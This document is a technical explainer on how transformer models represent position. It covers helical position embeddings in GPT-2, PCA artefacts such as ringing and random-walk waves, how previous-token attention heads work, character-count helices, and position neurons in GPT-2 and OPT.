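Waves also appear whenever the similarity between positions depends only on distance, whether or not any head uses them. To see this, we can do PCA using the matrix of dot products between the position vectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector of the dot-product matrix gives every position's coordinate along one principal direction, up to a constant factor, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along that direction.

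Take eight positions arranged in a ring, so that position 7 is next to position 0. Let every vector have a dot product of 1 with itself, ½ with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the others. Multiplying the matrix by a list of values $v_0,\dots,v_7$ gives, at position $s$,

$$v_s+\tfrac12v_{s-1}+\tfrac12v_{s+1}.$$

Now let $v_s=\cos(\pi ns/4)$, a wave that makes $n$ turns round the ring. Since $\cos(A-B)+\cos(A+B)=2\cos A\cos B$, the result is

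$$\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi n}{4}\right)\cos\frac{\pi ns}{4}.$$

The matrix only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector. The corresponding sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. For $n=1$, 2 and 3 the eigenvalues are 1.71, 1 and 0.29, each occurring twice. The constant wave, $n=0$, disappears when PCA subtracts the mean, and the eigenvalue for $n=4$ is 0. Each of the three cosine and sine pairs therefore places the positions on a circle, and the three circles hold 57%, 33% and 10% of the variance.

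The derivation works for any similarity that depends only on distance around a ring. The choice of similarity changes the sizes of the circles, but the principal directions are still sines and cosines.

Keeping only the larger circles also creates oscillations that were not in the original similarities. The table gives the dot products after subtracting the mean vector.

| Distance round the ring | All three circles | Two largest circles | Largest circle |
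|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.43 |

Similarity is flat from distance 2 onwards with all three circles, but with only two it falls and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and demonstrate it by compressing a similar ring of vectors from 150 dimensions to five. If a model has room for only a few circles, its position vectors can have periodic similarities even if the periodicity isn't useful.

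GPT-2's positions don't wrap around, so suppose we cut the eight-position ring by setting the similarity between positions 7 and 0 to zero. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean for simplicity, the eigenvalues become $1+\cos(\pi n/9)$, or 1.94, 1.77, 1.50 and so on, and the eigenvectors make half a turn, then about one turn, then about one and a half. The eigenvalues no longer come in equal pairs, so each direction has its own frequency, and the slowest one rises and falls only once over the row.

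A helix needs two directions with the same frequency to form its circle. A finite row of positions can have such a pair if the similarity between positions oscillates with distance, since $\cos(\omega(s-t))$ splits exactly into a cosine part and a sine part with frequency $\omega$. If similarity only declines with distance, the leading directions will usually be waves of increasing frequency. So similarity that depends only on distance can explain why the columns of GPT-2's table look like sine waves, but not why one frequency is strong enough to form a visible coil.

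### Symmetry in language statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use patterns in text to derive similarities that depend only on distance, but for words instead of positions. Their theory covers word2vec-style embeddings, which are learned from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The dot product of two such embeddings approximates a measure of how much more often the words co-occur than their individual frequencies would predict.

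For the names of the months, this measure depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. The year wraps around, so the ring derivation applies and the embeddings form circles. Historical years, by contrast, form a line with two ends. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval between two years, the theory predicts alternating sines and cosines whose frequencies are not whole numbers of turns, with larger amplitudes for the slower waves. Karkada and colleagues found that the theory's predictions closely match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

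When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to restore the order. The geometry therefore doesn't have to come from direct comparisons between the items on the curve.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts to other symmetries. In mathematics, a group is a set of reversible operations that can follow one another, such as the 12 rotations of the calendar. If the co-occurrence statistics stay the same under a group's operations, the group determines the basic patterns in the embeddings, and the statistics determine the size of each pattern. For the months, the patterns are sines and cosines.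 The paper also applies the theory to the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, whose statistics stay roughly the same when the music moves to another key or when its rising and falling intervals are swapped. The predicted chord vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned ones.

Applying this to GPT-2's position table requires an indirect inference. If training inputs fill all 1,024 positions, each position occurs once in every input, so every pair of positions co-occurs equally often. The symmetry would have to come from the tokens at those positions. When inputs begin at arbitrary points in long texts, the tokens at positions 100 and 103 are related, on average, in the same way as those at positions 600 and 603. Training would then tend to push the two pairs of position vectors into similar arrangements.

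Even then, the symmetry would be only approximate. Shifts along a finite row don't form a group, because shifting the last position forward takes it off the end. The early positions also differ from the rest because tokens there have little text before them. This can't by itself explain the frayed start of OpenAI's helices, because the Stanford models mostly lack that fraying. The statistics of ordinary word order can't fully explain the helical shape either, because Luo and Love's neuroscience models lacked GPT-2's strong oscillation even when they trained on text in normal order.

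### Could the helix come from PCA?

Sine waves in a PCA plot are weak evidence of anything periodic. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that they appear even for a random walk, where each point is the previous point plus an independent random step. The paper studied plots of how a network's weights change during training, but the result applies to any sequence of vectors.

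The reason is close to the one in the ring example. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the inverse of the dot-product matrix has 2 along its diagonal and −1 next to it, except at one corner. The same cosine identity shows that waves are its eigenvectors, approximately. Over $n$ steps, the coordinate along the $k$th principal direction is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, and its share of the variance is

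$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first three shares are 61%, 15% and 7%, or about 83% in total. Plotting any two of these coordinates against each other gives a smooth Lissajous curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked this with a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. They also got waves when the walk had momentum, or when a force pulled it back towards the centre.

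The same problem has misled researchers in other fields. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience, where PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape at shifted times. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a similar warning about plots of training over time, and treats a turning point in its own plots as meaningful only because a separate measure of the model's performance changes too.

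This objection doesn't make the smoothness of GPT-2's table an artefact, since the table started as random numbers and training made it smooth. But once neighbouring rows are similar, it is not surprising that three directions capture a large share of the variance. They capture 90% in GPT-2 small, which is not far above the 83% for a random walk, and a smoother path could easily exceed both. The comparison is rough because the random-walk result assumes many more dimensions than steps, whereas GPT-2's table has more rows than columns.

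The plot's shape is somewhat better evidence. For a random walk, the first coordinate moves steadily from one end to the other, while the second and third together trace a single loop with a tail at each end. In three dimensions this could look like one turn of a helix, but a random walk can't produce several turns of similar size, because the second and third directions have different frequencies. A helix with several regular loops is therefore harder to dismiss than one with a single loop, and by this test the Stanford models, which have extra loops, are stronger cases than OpenAI's.

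Better still, we can check for periodicity without using PCA at all. If a random walk starts at the origin and has many dimensions, the expected dot product between points $s$ and $t$ is proportional to the smaller of the two indices. For $s<t$, their cosine similarity is then approximately

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s}\sqrt{t}}=\sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}.$$

In a random walk, the cosine similarity is 0.5 between points 100 and 400 and 0.33 between points 100 and 900. It falls steadily as the second point moves away and never rises again. With a pull towards the centre, the similarity eventually decays exponentially with distance, which isn't periodic either. The raw cosine similarities between GPT-2's rows do fall and rise again, as Finnveden noticed and Luo and Love measured in all four sizes. PCA can't have caused this because the calculation doesn't use it, so the position vectors really do return towards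 directions they pointed in earlier.

The oscillation appears in the raw similarities, so it isn't an artifact of PCA, but this doesn't show what purpose it serves, if any. As in the eight-position example, compressing positions into a few dimensions makes their actual similarities oscillate. Periodic similarities are therefore consistent with attention heads rotating the curve to attend to earlier positions, but also with the position table coiling only because it has few dimensions available.

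### Character counts in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues studied a similar curve whose use is easier to test. Text wrapped to a fixed width has a newline wherever the next word would not fit. To predict these newlines, a model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last one. Its input doesn't contain this number, and tokens vary in length, so the model must infer it.

Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages, and the first three showed a curve like a helix. The researchers cite GPT-2's position vectors as one of the earliest examples of the same pattern. Claude has no table of character counts, so the curve can't be a peculiarity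 of learned position tables. Several attention heads produce the curve together. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs curves.

A later set of heads compares the character count with the width of earlier lines. Their query and key matrices twist one curve relative to the other, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. Each head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. This mechanism closely resembles the rotation argument for position, but the fixed offset is in characters instead of tokens. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can. The character-count curve is also roughly as regular as the rotation argument requires. Sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of its variance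 than the same number of PCA directions, even though the curve represents higher counts less precisely.

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the model. Removing the directions that contain the curve made predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. In one prompt, where the line so far had 42 characters, they replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another. Changing only the six leading directions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. So the model uses a token's place on the curve to decide when to break lines, but these experiments don't establish that it needs a curve of this shape.

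Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, came closer to testing the shape. They found a similar curve in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the average vectors. Two coordinates rotated as the character count increased, and the third grew almost steadily. Removing these three directions sharply increased the error in the model's line breaks, while removing three random ones had little or no effect. This is a weak comparison, because three random directions out of thousands contain very little of the information in the residual stream. Removing the whole subspace also destroys the count along with the shape.

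Todd and colleagues then trained small additions to the model in two ways. They trained one version to predict newlines as usual, and the other only to move its internal vectors closer to a perfect helix, with no feedback on its predictions.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average line-break error, in characters | Share of variance that an ideal helix explains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 69% |
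| Trained to predict newlines | 4.6 | 73% |
| Trained to match a helix | 7.3 | 93% |

Training towards a helix nearly halved the error, but most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the model, and a cleaner helix did little by itself. Ordinary training reduced the error even more while hardly changing the fit to a helix. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying certain other directions, or copying from later layers, recovered much of the improvement.

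The evidence that models use the directions containing the curve is thus stronger than the evidence that they need a helix. Researchers could test whether the helical shape matters in GPT-2 by bending the position table into a less regular curve, keeping neighbouring rows as far apart as before, and measuring how much the predictions worsen. If heads depend on a uniform rotation, the new curve should do worse even though each position is still as easy to tell from its neighbours. The researchers would also need to retrain the model's other weights, which have adapted to the existing table, because any sudden change to the table could make predictions worse.

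## How do GPT-2's attention heads find the previous token?

Many of GPT-2 small's attention heads attend mainly to the previous token. The model can use this to rejoin a word split into two tokens, or to copy a phrase from earlier in the prompt. These heads could in principle find the previous token by rotating the current position's vector back one step along the helix. In August 2023, a month after describing the helix in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia published evidence that the main previous-token heads work differently. The early ones give higher scores to later tokens in general. The causal mask then removes the tokens after the current one, and a separate effect lowers the current token's score, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

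GPT-2's attention heads differ in how strongly they attend to the previous token. Yedidia averaged each head's attention over a set of prompts and found that 69 of the 144 heads attended more to the previous token than to the token at any other distance. To rank these 69 heads, Yedidia divided each head's attention at its second most attended distance by its attention to the previous token, so a lower ratio means a stronger preference for the previous token. The ratio was 0.01 for L4H11, 0.18 for L5H6, 0.33 for both L2H2 and L3H3, and at least 0.43 for the rest.

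Suppose that attention falls by the same factor $q$ with each further step back and that the current token gets none. The previous token's share is then

$$\frac{1}{1+q+q^2+\cdots}=1-q.$$

About two thirds of the attention would go to the previous token at a ratio of 0.33, and 99% at a ratio of 0.01. Yedidia gives similar shares for L3H3 and L4H11 respectively, although attention in real heads need not decline by a constant ratio.

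### Averaging neighbouring position vectors

Yedidia tested how much GPT-2 depends on exact position vectors by averaging them in groups of consecutive positions. With groups of ten, positions 500 to 509 all get the same vector, which gives a token's approximate position but not its order within the group. Groups of 5, 10 or 20 barely changed GPT-2's output. Performance started to break down only at groups of about 50 to 100.

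One test prompt contained a series of requests to repeat a quoted string exactly, each followed by the correct reply. When the last string was "apple orange", GPT-2 gave a probability of over 99% to "apple" or a variant of it as the first word of the reply. When the string was "orange apple", it gave "orange" just as high a probability. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten didn't change this, even though it gives neighbouring tokens the same vector nine times out of ten. Heads L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 also kept nearly the same attention patterns.

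The model must therefore have another source of information about the order of nearby tokens. The causal mask is the obvious candidate. Yedidia proposes that some early heads attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, and that their outputs give later heads a usable position signal.

A simplified calculation shows how a head that attends evenly to every token so far could restore the missing order. The calculation ignores LayerNorm and sets the coordinate along the helix's axis equal to the position number. Averaging in groups of ten gives positions 500 to 509 the same coordinate, 504.5. The head outputs the average coordinate up to each position, which rises by about half a unit per position, from 250.0 at position 500 to 254.5 at position 509. Each position in the group therefore has a different value.

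This works only because the averaged table still provides approximate positions. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) shows algebraically that if the value vectors have the same mean at every position, perfectly even attention produces the same mean output at every position too.

In a second experiment, Yedidia left the position table intact and instead set the attention weight on the previous token to zero at every fifth position in layers 0 to 3. This visibly disrupted L4H11's pattern in layer 4, although every position still had its own exact vector. L4H11 therefore depends on information that earlier heads carry forward from the previous token. The experiment doesn't show whether that information is a position signal or a copy of the previous token's content, since blocking the attention removes both.

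### Extended positional embeddings

To see what position signal the later layers receive, Yedidia gave GPT-2 a prompt of one token, such as "hello", repeated 1,024 times. Yedidia recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer and subtracted its average over all positions, which removes whatever is specific to the token. The remaining vectors, one per position, are the extended positional embeddings. Averaging the results over 100 different tokens made little difference.

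Before layer 0, the extended embeddings are the rows of the position table with their mean subtracted. By layer 2, they still form a helix in nearly the same three-dimensional space. The angles between the three leading directions of the two sets are only 8, 9 and 10 degrees. But the curve within that space is different, so weights that suit the input table would not extract the position signal correctly in layer 2. The extended embeddings beyond layer 0 also have about a third as many entries far from zero, which Yedidia could not explain.

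The causal mask can't produce a position signal by itself in this prompt. Without the position table, every position would have the same vector, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector. The extended embeddings are therefore the table's information after attention and MLPs have transformed it. They don't include any position information that the model computes from differences between tokens.

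### How the early heads single out one token

If a head rotates its query to point at a target position $c$, the score of a key at position $s$ is proportional to $\cos(\omega(s-c))$, which is almost flat near its peak. The query could instead point along the curve's tangent at $c$, toward increasing position. The score would then be proportional to $\sin(\omega(s-c))$, which rises steadily as $s$ passes $c$ instead of peaking there.

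On a helix with two turns over 1,024 positions, moving one step from the target changes the sine by 0.012, about 160 times as much as it changes the cosine. A head would have to multiply the sine by about 80 to give each position $e$ times the weight of the one before it, and the cosine by about 13,000 to get a similar contrast. Yedidia argues that the larger differences matter because token vectors and other outputs leak into the position directions and could easily outweigh small ones.

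L2H2's scores fit the tangent method. Before masking, scores near the current position are higher for later tokens than for earlier ones. Without the mask, the head would attend to tokens well ahead of the current one. The mask removes those tokens, so the highest remaining scores belong to the most recent tokens.

The sine would cause a problem further back, however, because it peaks again three quarters of a turn earlier, 384 positions before the target. As with the cosine, a steady rise along the axis could outweigh this distant peak. Using only the model's weights, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues found both a steady rise and a wave in GPT-2's first attention layer (*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025).

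Kamoda and colleagues add two terms to the earlier split of attention scores into four token and position terms. Both come from a learned bias, the same for every token, that GPT-2 adds to each head's queries. One depends only on the key's token, and the other only on the key's position. The term for the key's position rises almost steadily through the input. The term that compares two position vectors contains a wave but also tends to favour nearby tokens. When they added these two position terms together and applied the softmax, attention concentrated on the nearest tokens and the wave almost disappeared.

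On real text from OpenWebText, the first layer's head 7 behaved as this calculation predicted, but head 1 attended mostly to the current token because its scores are much higher for identical tokens. The weights support the idea that rising scores and the mask together make a head attend to recent tokens. That isn't enough to make a previous-token head, because the current token is more recent than the previous one.

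L2H2 seems to solve this with the opposite preference from head 1. Its scores are unusually low where a token attends to itself, and it attends less to tokens whose vectors match the current token's. Yedidia calls this negative self-attention. The table illustrates the method with five invented scores for the current token "cold" in the sentence "it was very cold today". Scores rise by 1 per position, and a match lowers a score by 3.

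| | it | was | very | cold | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After lowering the match | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After the causal mask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −∞ |
| Attention weight | 8% | 22% | 61% | 8% | 0% |

The previous token, "very", gets most of the attention, although no part of the calculation is specific to the position one step back. For this to happen, the reduction for a match only has to be larger than the rise in score over one position. The rise of 1 is realistic for L2H2. If attention falls to 0.33 of its value with each step back, the scores must rise by about 1.1 per position.

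The same arithmetic shows why the head can fail to find the previous token when a token is repeated. When the current token is the second "very" in "it was very very cold", the previous token is also a match, so its score falls from 2 to −1. The four visible scores become 0, 1, −1 and 0, giving weights of 20%, 53%, 7% and 20%. The head now attends mainly to "was", two places back. Yedidia observed that previous-token heads, including L4H11, do have difficulty when the same token occurs twice in a row.

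If every token is the same, all the scores fall by 3, so the reduction cancels out. The current token then gets the most attention, 64% when there are four positions. This weakens Yedidia's measurement of extended embeddings, which used a prompt of 1,024 identical tokens, because the early previous-token heads should fail on such a prompt. Repeating a different token doesn't avoid the problem. A better check would compare the extended embeddings with the average vector at each position over ordinary texts.

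Other transformers can find the previous token more directly. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines the two-layer model whose position table also forms a helix. Using only the position vectors, without the token vectors, the post found that head L0H3's score from position 8 peaked at position 7. Positions 6 and 8 had much lower scores, roughly equal to each other. After the softmax, almost all the attention went to position 7.

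Another head in the same layer put about 59% of its attention on the token two places back when its input was only position vectors. Training can therefore produce methods other than GPT-2's indirect one, and a learned table can be precise enough to pick out a single position. L0H3's peak was less sharp when random tokens were added. It split most of its attention between the previous token and the start token, and put about 7% each on the current token and the one two places back.

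### How L4H11 combines earlier signals

L4H11 is far more precise than the early heads, and its scores are unusually high at the previous token rather than unusually low at the current one. Yedidia argues that a head can't do this just by comparing tokens, so L4H11 must use information from earlier layers. The two-layer model is a counterexample to the general argument because its first-layer head has the same kind of peak. Experiments provide better evidence about L4H11 itself.

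Yedidia proposes that L4H11 collects signals from several less reliable heads, including L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. All six have reduced scores at the current token. Each adds information about the previous token to the current token's residual stream, though often mixed with information about other tokens. L4H11 could combine these outputs to identify the previous token more reliably than any one of the six heads does.

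To test this, Yedidia averaged the extended embeddings in groups of ten just before particular layers. Averaging before layer 2 largely removed L2H2's previous-token pattern, but averaging before layer 4 had little effect on L4H11. By layer 4, the early heads have already found the previous token and added their outputs, so L4H11 no longer needs a precise position signal. Averaging the input table did so little harm to L2H2 because the first two layers could still restore the order, whereas averaging just before layer 2 also removes the restored signal.

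An intervention on a copying task showed that L4H11's output can affect GPT-2's predictions. GPT-2 copies text using induction heads, which attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current token. Suppose the string "ninja turtle pirate" has appeared once and the model has started repeating it with "ninja". An induction head attends to "turtle", which followed "ninja" the first time, and raises the probability that "turtle" comes next. It can do this only if an earlier head has recorded at "turtle" that the previous token was "ninja".

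GPT-2 normally gave "turtle" a probability of 99% in this example. Yedidia changed L4H11's attention so that it linked "ninja" with "pirate" instead, and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. So giving one head the wrong previous token can change which token the model copies.

When L4H11's output wasn't doubled, the probabilities hardly changed. Yedidia suggests that later layers still use the early previous-token heads directly, so L4H11 has to outweigh their correct signals. This is plausible, but doubling L4H11's output also gives later layers a stronger signal than they normally receive. The experiment therefore shows that L4H11 can change the copied word, but it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that head.

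### Positional kernels

Yedidia's account divides a head's behaviour into a preference for certain positions and a reaction to the tokens there. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, makes this division precise for GPT-2 small's first layer. If a score is the sum of a position part and a content part, exponentiating it in the softmax turns the sum into a product. The attention from position $n$ to position $i$ is then

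$$\text{attention}_i=\frac{\text{pos}_i\cdot\text{content}_i}{\sum_{j\le n}\text{pos}_j\cdot\text{content}_j}.$$

The values $\text{pos}_i$ sum to one and form the head's positional kernel, which is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. LayerNorm makes the split approximate. For the six heads in Gibson's main analysis, the approximation typically misplaces about 5% of the attention.

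In the "cold" example, the kernel is 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% over the four visible tokens, so it peaks at the current token. The content factor is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, for the current token and 1 for the others. Multiplying the kernel by the content factor and rescaling gives the weights in the table, with 61% on the previous token. If Yedidia's explanation is right, the early previous-token heads should have kernels that peak at the current token, and their content factors should shift attention back one token. Studying the kernels of L2H2 and L3H3 could check this prediction.

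First-layer kernels fall into three types. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend to nearby tokens, heads 5 and 11 attend almost evenly over the whole input, and the other heads' attention declines slowly with distance. The kernels change little with the current token and mostly keep their shape as its position changes, so the first layer treats a given distance roughly the same way throughout the input.

These types help explain which heads the averaging affected. After a quick look at plots of all 144 heads, Yedidia reported that averaging the input table made little difference to most but mattered for L0H4 and L0H7, which both have local kernels. According to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, local heads attend mainly to the last five tokens, whereas six of the slowly declining heads spread their attention over about 50. A head that attends mainly to five tokens loses most of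 its position information when groups of ten positions have the same vector. First-layer heads also have no earlier attention layer to restore it.

If attention in the slowly declining heads falls by a factor of $e$ over 50 tokens, the original weights within a group of ten differ by at most about 17%, so making them equal changes little. Within a group of 100, the largest weight would be about seven times the smallest. This may partly explain why GPT-2's performance starts to break down at groups of 50 to 100, although many other heads could also be responsible.

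The local heads seem to combine position with specific word patterns. For head 7, Kamoda and colleagues ranked all 50,257 vocabulary entries by their content scores for the token "iens", the second half of "sapiens". The first half, "sap" with a leading space, ranked highest. Together with a preference for recent tokens, such scores would help the model rejoin split words without a general-purpose search for the previous token.

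Gibson also estimated kernels for later layers by averaging each head's keys at each position over about 500 texts. Layer 1 has many broad kernels, while local ones are common in layers 2 to 4, which contain L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. This order fits Yedidia's account, in which broad heads prepare a position signal that previous-token heads then use. But kernels are less reliable in these later layers because a key can also contain position information that depends on the text, such as how many sentences precede the token.

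### Replication and related tests

Yedidia's evidence comes from one model and a few prompts. Most of it is plots of attention patterns, often for only 50 tokens of a single text, without measurements of prediction error over a large dataset. Although Yedidia published the code, nobody appears to have replicated the averaging and blocking experiments. Negative self-attention has the least independent support, because the first-layer studies don't cover the heads where Yedidia observed it.

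More systematic experiments support a related claim, that later layers use a transformed version of the position table. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the strong attention that many heads give to the first token, whatever that token is. They added to each position vector the output that the first layer's MLP produces from that vector alone, and called the sum the effective positional encoding. It resembles Yedidia's extended embeddings but leaves out the contribution of attention.

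Ran-Milo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn from ordinary language, mathematics and code. In the middle and later layers, tokens in the second half of an input gave 56% of their attention to the first token. Swapping the effective encodings of the first two positions after the first layer reduced this to 3.5%. Swapping the raw position vectors at the same point had almost no effect. So at least for the first token, later layers depend on the position vectors as processed by the MLP. These results don't show whether later layers also use the processed vectors to tell neighbouring tokens apart.

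The table may still be important even though GPT-2 tolerates averaging. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) reports that shifting whole texts to later positions, which preserves the distances between tokens, drastically changes attention patterns in every layer of GPT-2. Predictions seem more stable. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), GPT-2's most likely next token stayed the same after moderate shifts.

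Averaging in small groups moves each position vector a short way along the curve, but a shift can move it much further. A shift also leaves no token with the unusual vector for position 0. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced that vector with the one for position 1, attention to the first token fell from 56% to under 2%. Losing the position 0 vector could therefore explain some of the change in attention patterns after a shift, even if the heads can still find the previous token.

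## Which neurons respond to position, and what do they do?

Some of GPT-2's MLP neurons have activations that rise and fall with position and hardly depend on the text. Models in Meta's OPT family have similar neurons, and in the smaller models some of these neurons are active only within certain ranges of positions. Researchers have described in some detail when these neurons are active, but there is much less evidence about what later layers do with their outputs.

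### Measuring how much position explains

One way to find position neurons is to ask how much less a neuron's activation varies once we know the position. If $a$ is the activation and $t$ the position, the share of variance that position explains is

$$1-\frac{\text{E}[\text{Var}(a\mid t)]}{\text{Var}(a)}.$$

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) used this measure on translation models and found that many of the neurons it ranked as most important tracked position in the sentence. The paper suggests that position is simple enough to fit into a few neurons, whereas information about the current token often spreads over many.

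Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, used mutual information instead. They recorded only whether each neuron was active. This is clear-cut in OPT because its neurons use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero. Let $f_t$ be the share of texts in which a neuron is active at position $t$, and let $f$ be the average of $f_t$ over all $T$ positions. The mutual information is

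$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\ln\frac{f_t}{f}+(1-f_t)\ln\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right].$$

The score is 0 if a neuron is equally active at every position, and it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05 on texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of code.

The two measures can disagree, as some invented neurons show. Each has an activation of either 0 or 1.

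| When the neuron is active, over 2,048 positions | Mutual information | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Always in one quarter of the positions, never elsewhere | 0.56 | 100% |
| For 30% of tokens in the first half and 70% in the second | 0.08 | 16% |
| For 40% of tokens in the first half and 60% in the second | 0.02 | 4% |
| Only at the first four positions | 0.01 | 100% |

The second neuron passes the threshold of 0.05 even though most of its variation comes from the text. The last one is completely determined by position but fails because it is almost always off. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether a neuron is active, which is small for such a neuron. Voita and colleagues started looking for position neurons because they had noticed some that were active only at the first few positions, so their threshold may exclude some of the purest cases.

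### Position neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found position neurons while studying which neurons reappear when the same model is trained again. They used Stanford's GPT-2 models, with five versions each of the small and medium sizes that started from different random weights. For each size, they took one model and correlated its neurons' activations with those of every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens of varied text. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

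$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right).$$

The first term is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$. The second is its highest correlation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of that model, which shows how good a match to expect if individual neurons had no special role.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

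Some of them were position neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues identified using Voita's method of computing the mutual information between activation and position. These neurons were concentrated in layers 0 to 2. The paper plots average activation against position for more than 20 of them but gives no total. The curves vary in shape, and some are close to sine waves. The paper's correlations come from inputs of 512 tokens, so they cover only half of GPT-2's possible positions.

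The first layer has a few dozen position neurons, even though its MLP weights as a whole are largely insensitive to the leading position directions. So few neurons among 3,072 would hardly affect the layer's overall sensitivity.

Neurons in different models can match closely even when their activations peak at different positions, as long as each model's neurons cover all positions evenly. A match therefore doesn't mean that training always produces neurons for the same positions. Suppose each model has ten neurons whose activations follow sine waves of the same period, with peaks 36 degrees apart. Each wave in one model is then at most 18 degrees from some wave in the other. Over whole periods, the correlation between two such waves is the cosine of their phase difference, so each wave has a match with a correlation of at least 0.95.

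Two other groups of universal neurons are related to position. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the start token. This token normally comes first, so we can't tell from ordinary inputs whether the neurons respond to the token or to position 0. Other neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6, respond to features of the previous token, such as whether it contains a comma. These depend on relative position, but they aren't position neurons because their activation also depends on the text.

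Gurnee and colleagues call the presence of position neurons "potentially unexpected", because the position table could learn to supply their outputs directly. One possible reason for having both is that first-layer neurons add their output after the first attention layer has read the table. The neurons could therefore give later layers a position signal that would be unhelpful to the first layer's heads. Nobody appears to have tested this.

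A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), tracks universal neurons across five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, but doesn't discuss position neurons. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and over 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

When Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, the models' predictions changed substantially, and the first layer's universal neurons had by far the largest effect. This effect can't be attributed to position neurons, because the most common universal neurons in the first two layers respond to particular words or parts of words. Zeroing all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, reportedly changed very little, which is surprising enough to need replication.

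### Position neurons across model sizes in OPT

Voita and colleagues examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They sorted the position neurons into four patterns by how often each neuron was active at each position.

| Pattern | How often the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Rises and falls repeatedly; in the clearest cases, always active in certain ranges and never outside them |
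| Both extremes | Always in some positions and never in others, usually switching once |
| One extreme | Reaches either "always" or "never" over some range, but not both |
| Other | Depends strongly on position without settling at either extreme |

Each pattern has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version of the first three, the neuron is active for exactly 0% or 100% of texts over the relevant ranges. In the weak version, the percentage is only close to 0% or 100%, so the text still has some influence.

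The smallest model has the clearest example of neurons dividing up the positions. Ten neurons in its second layer have strong oscillatory patterns, and their ranges are similar but shifted relative to each other. Together they cover every position, and removing any one would leave a gap.

Oscillatory neurons are the most frequent type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models have none, and instead have neurons with one or both extremes. Neurons with both extremes disappear between 13 and 66 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues plot the individual neurons of each model by layer instead of giving totals.

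They suggest that larger models depend less on absolute position and more on something meaningful in the text. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from examining neurons one at a time. A larger model could encode the same information about position across many neurons that each fall below the threshold. A probe trained on all the neurons in a layer could test this.

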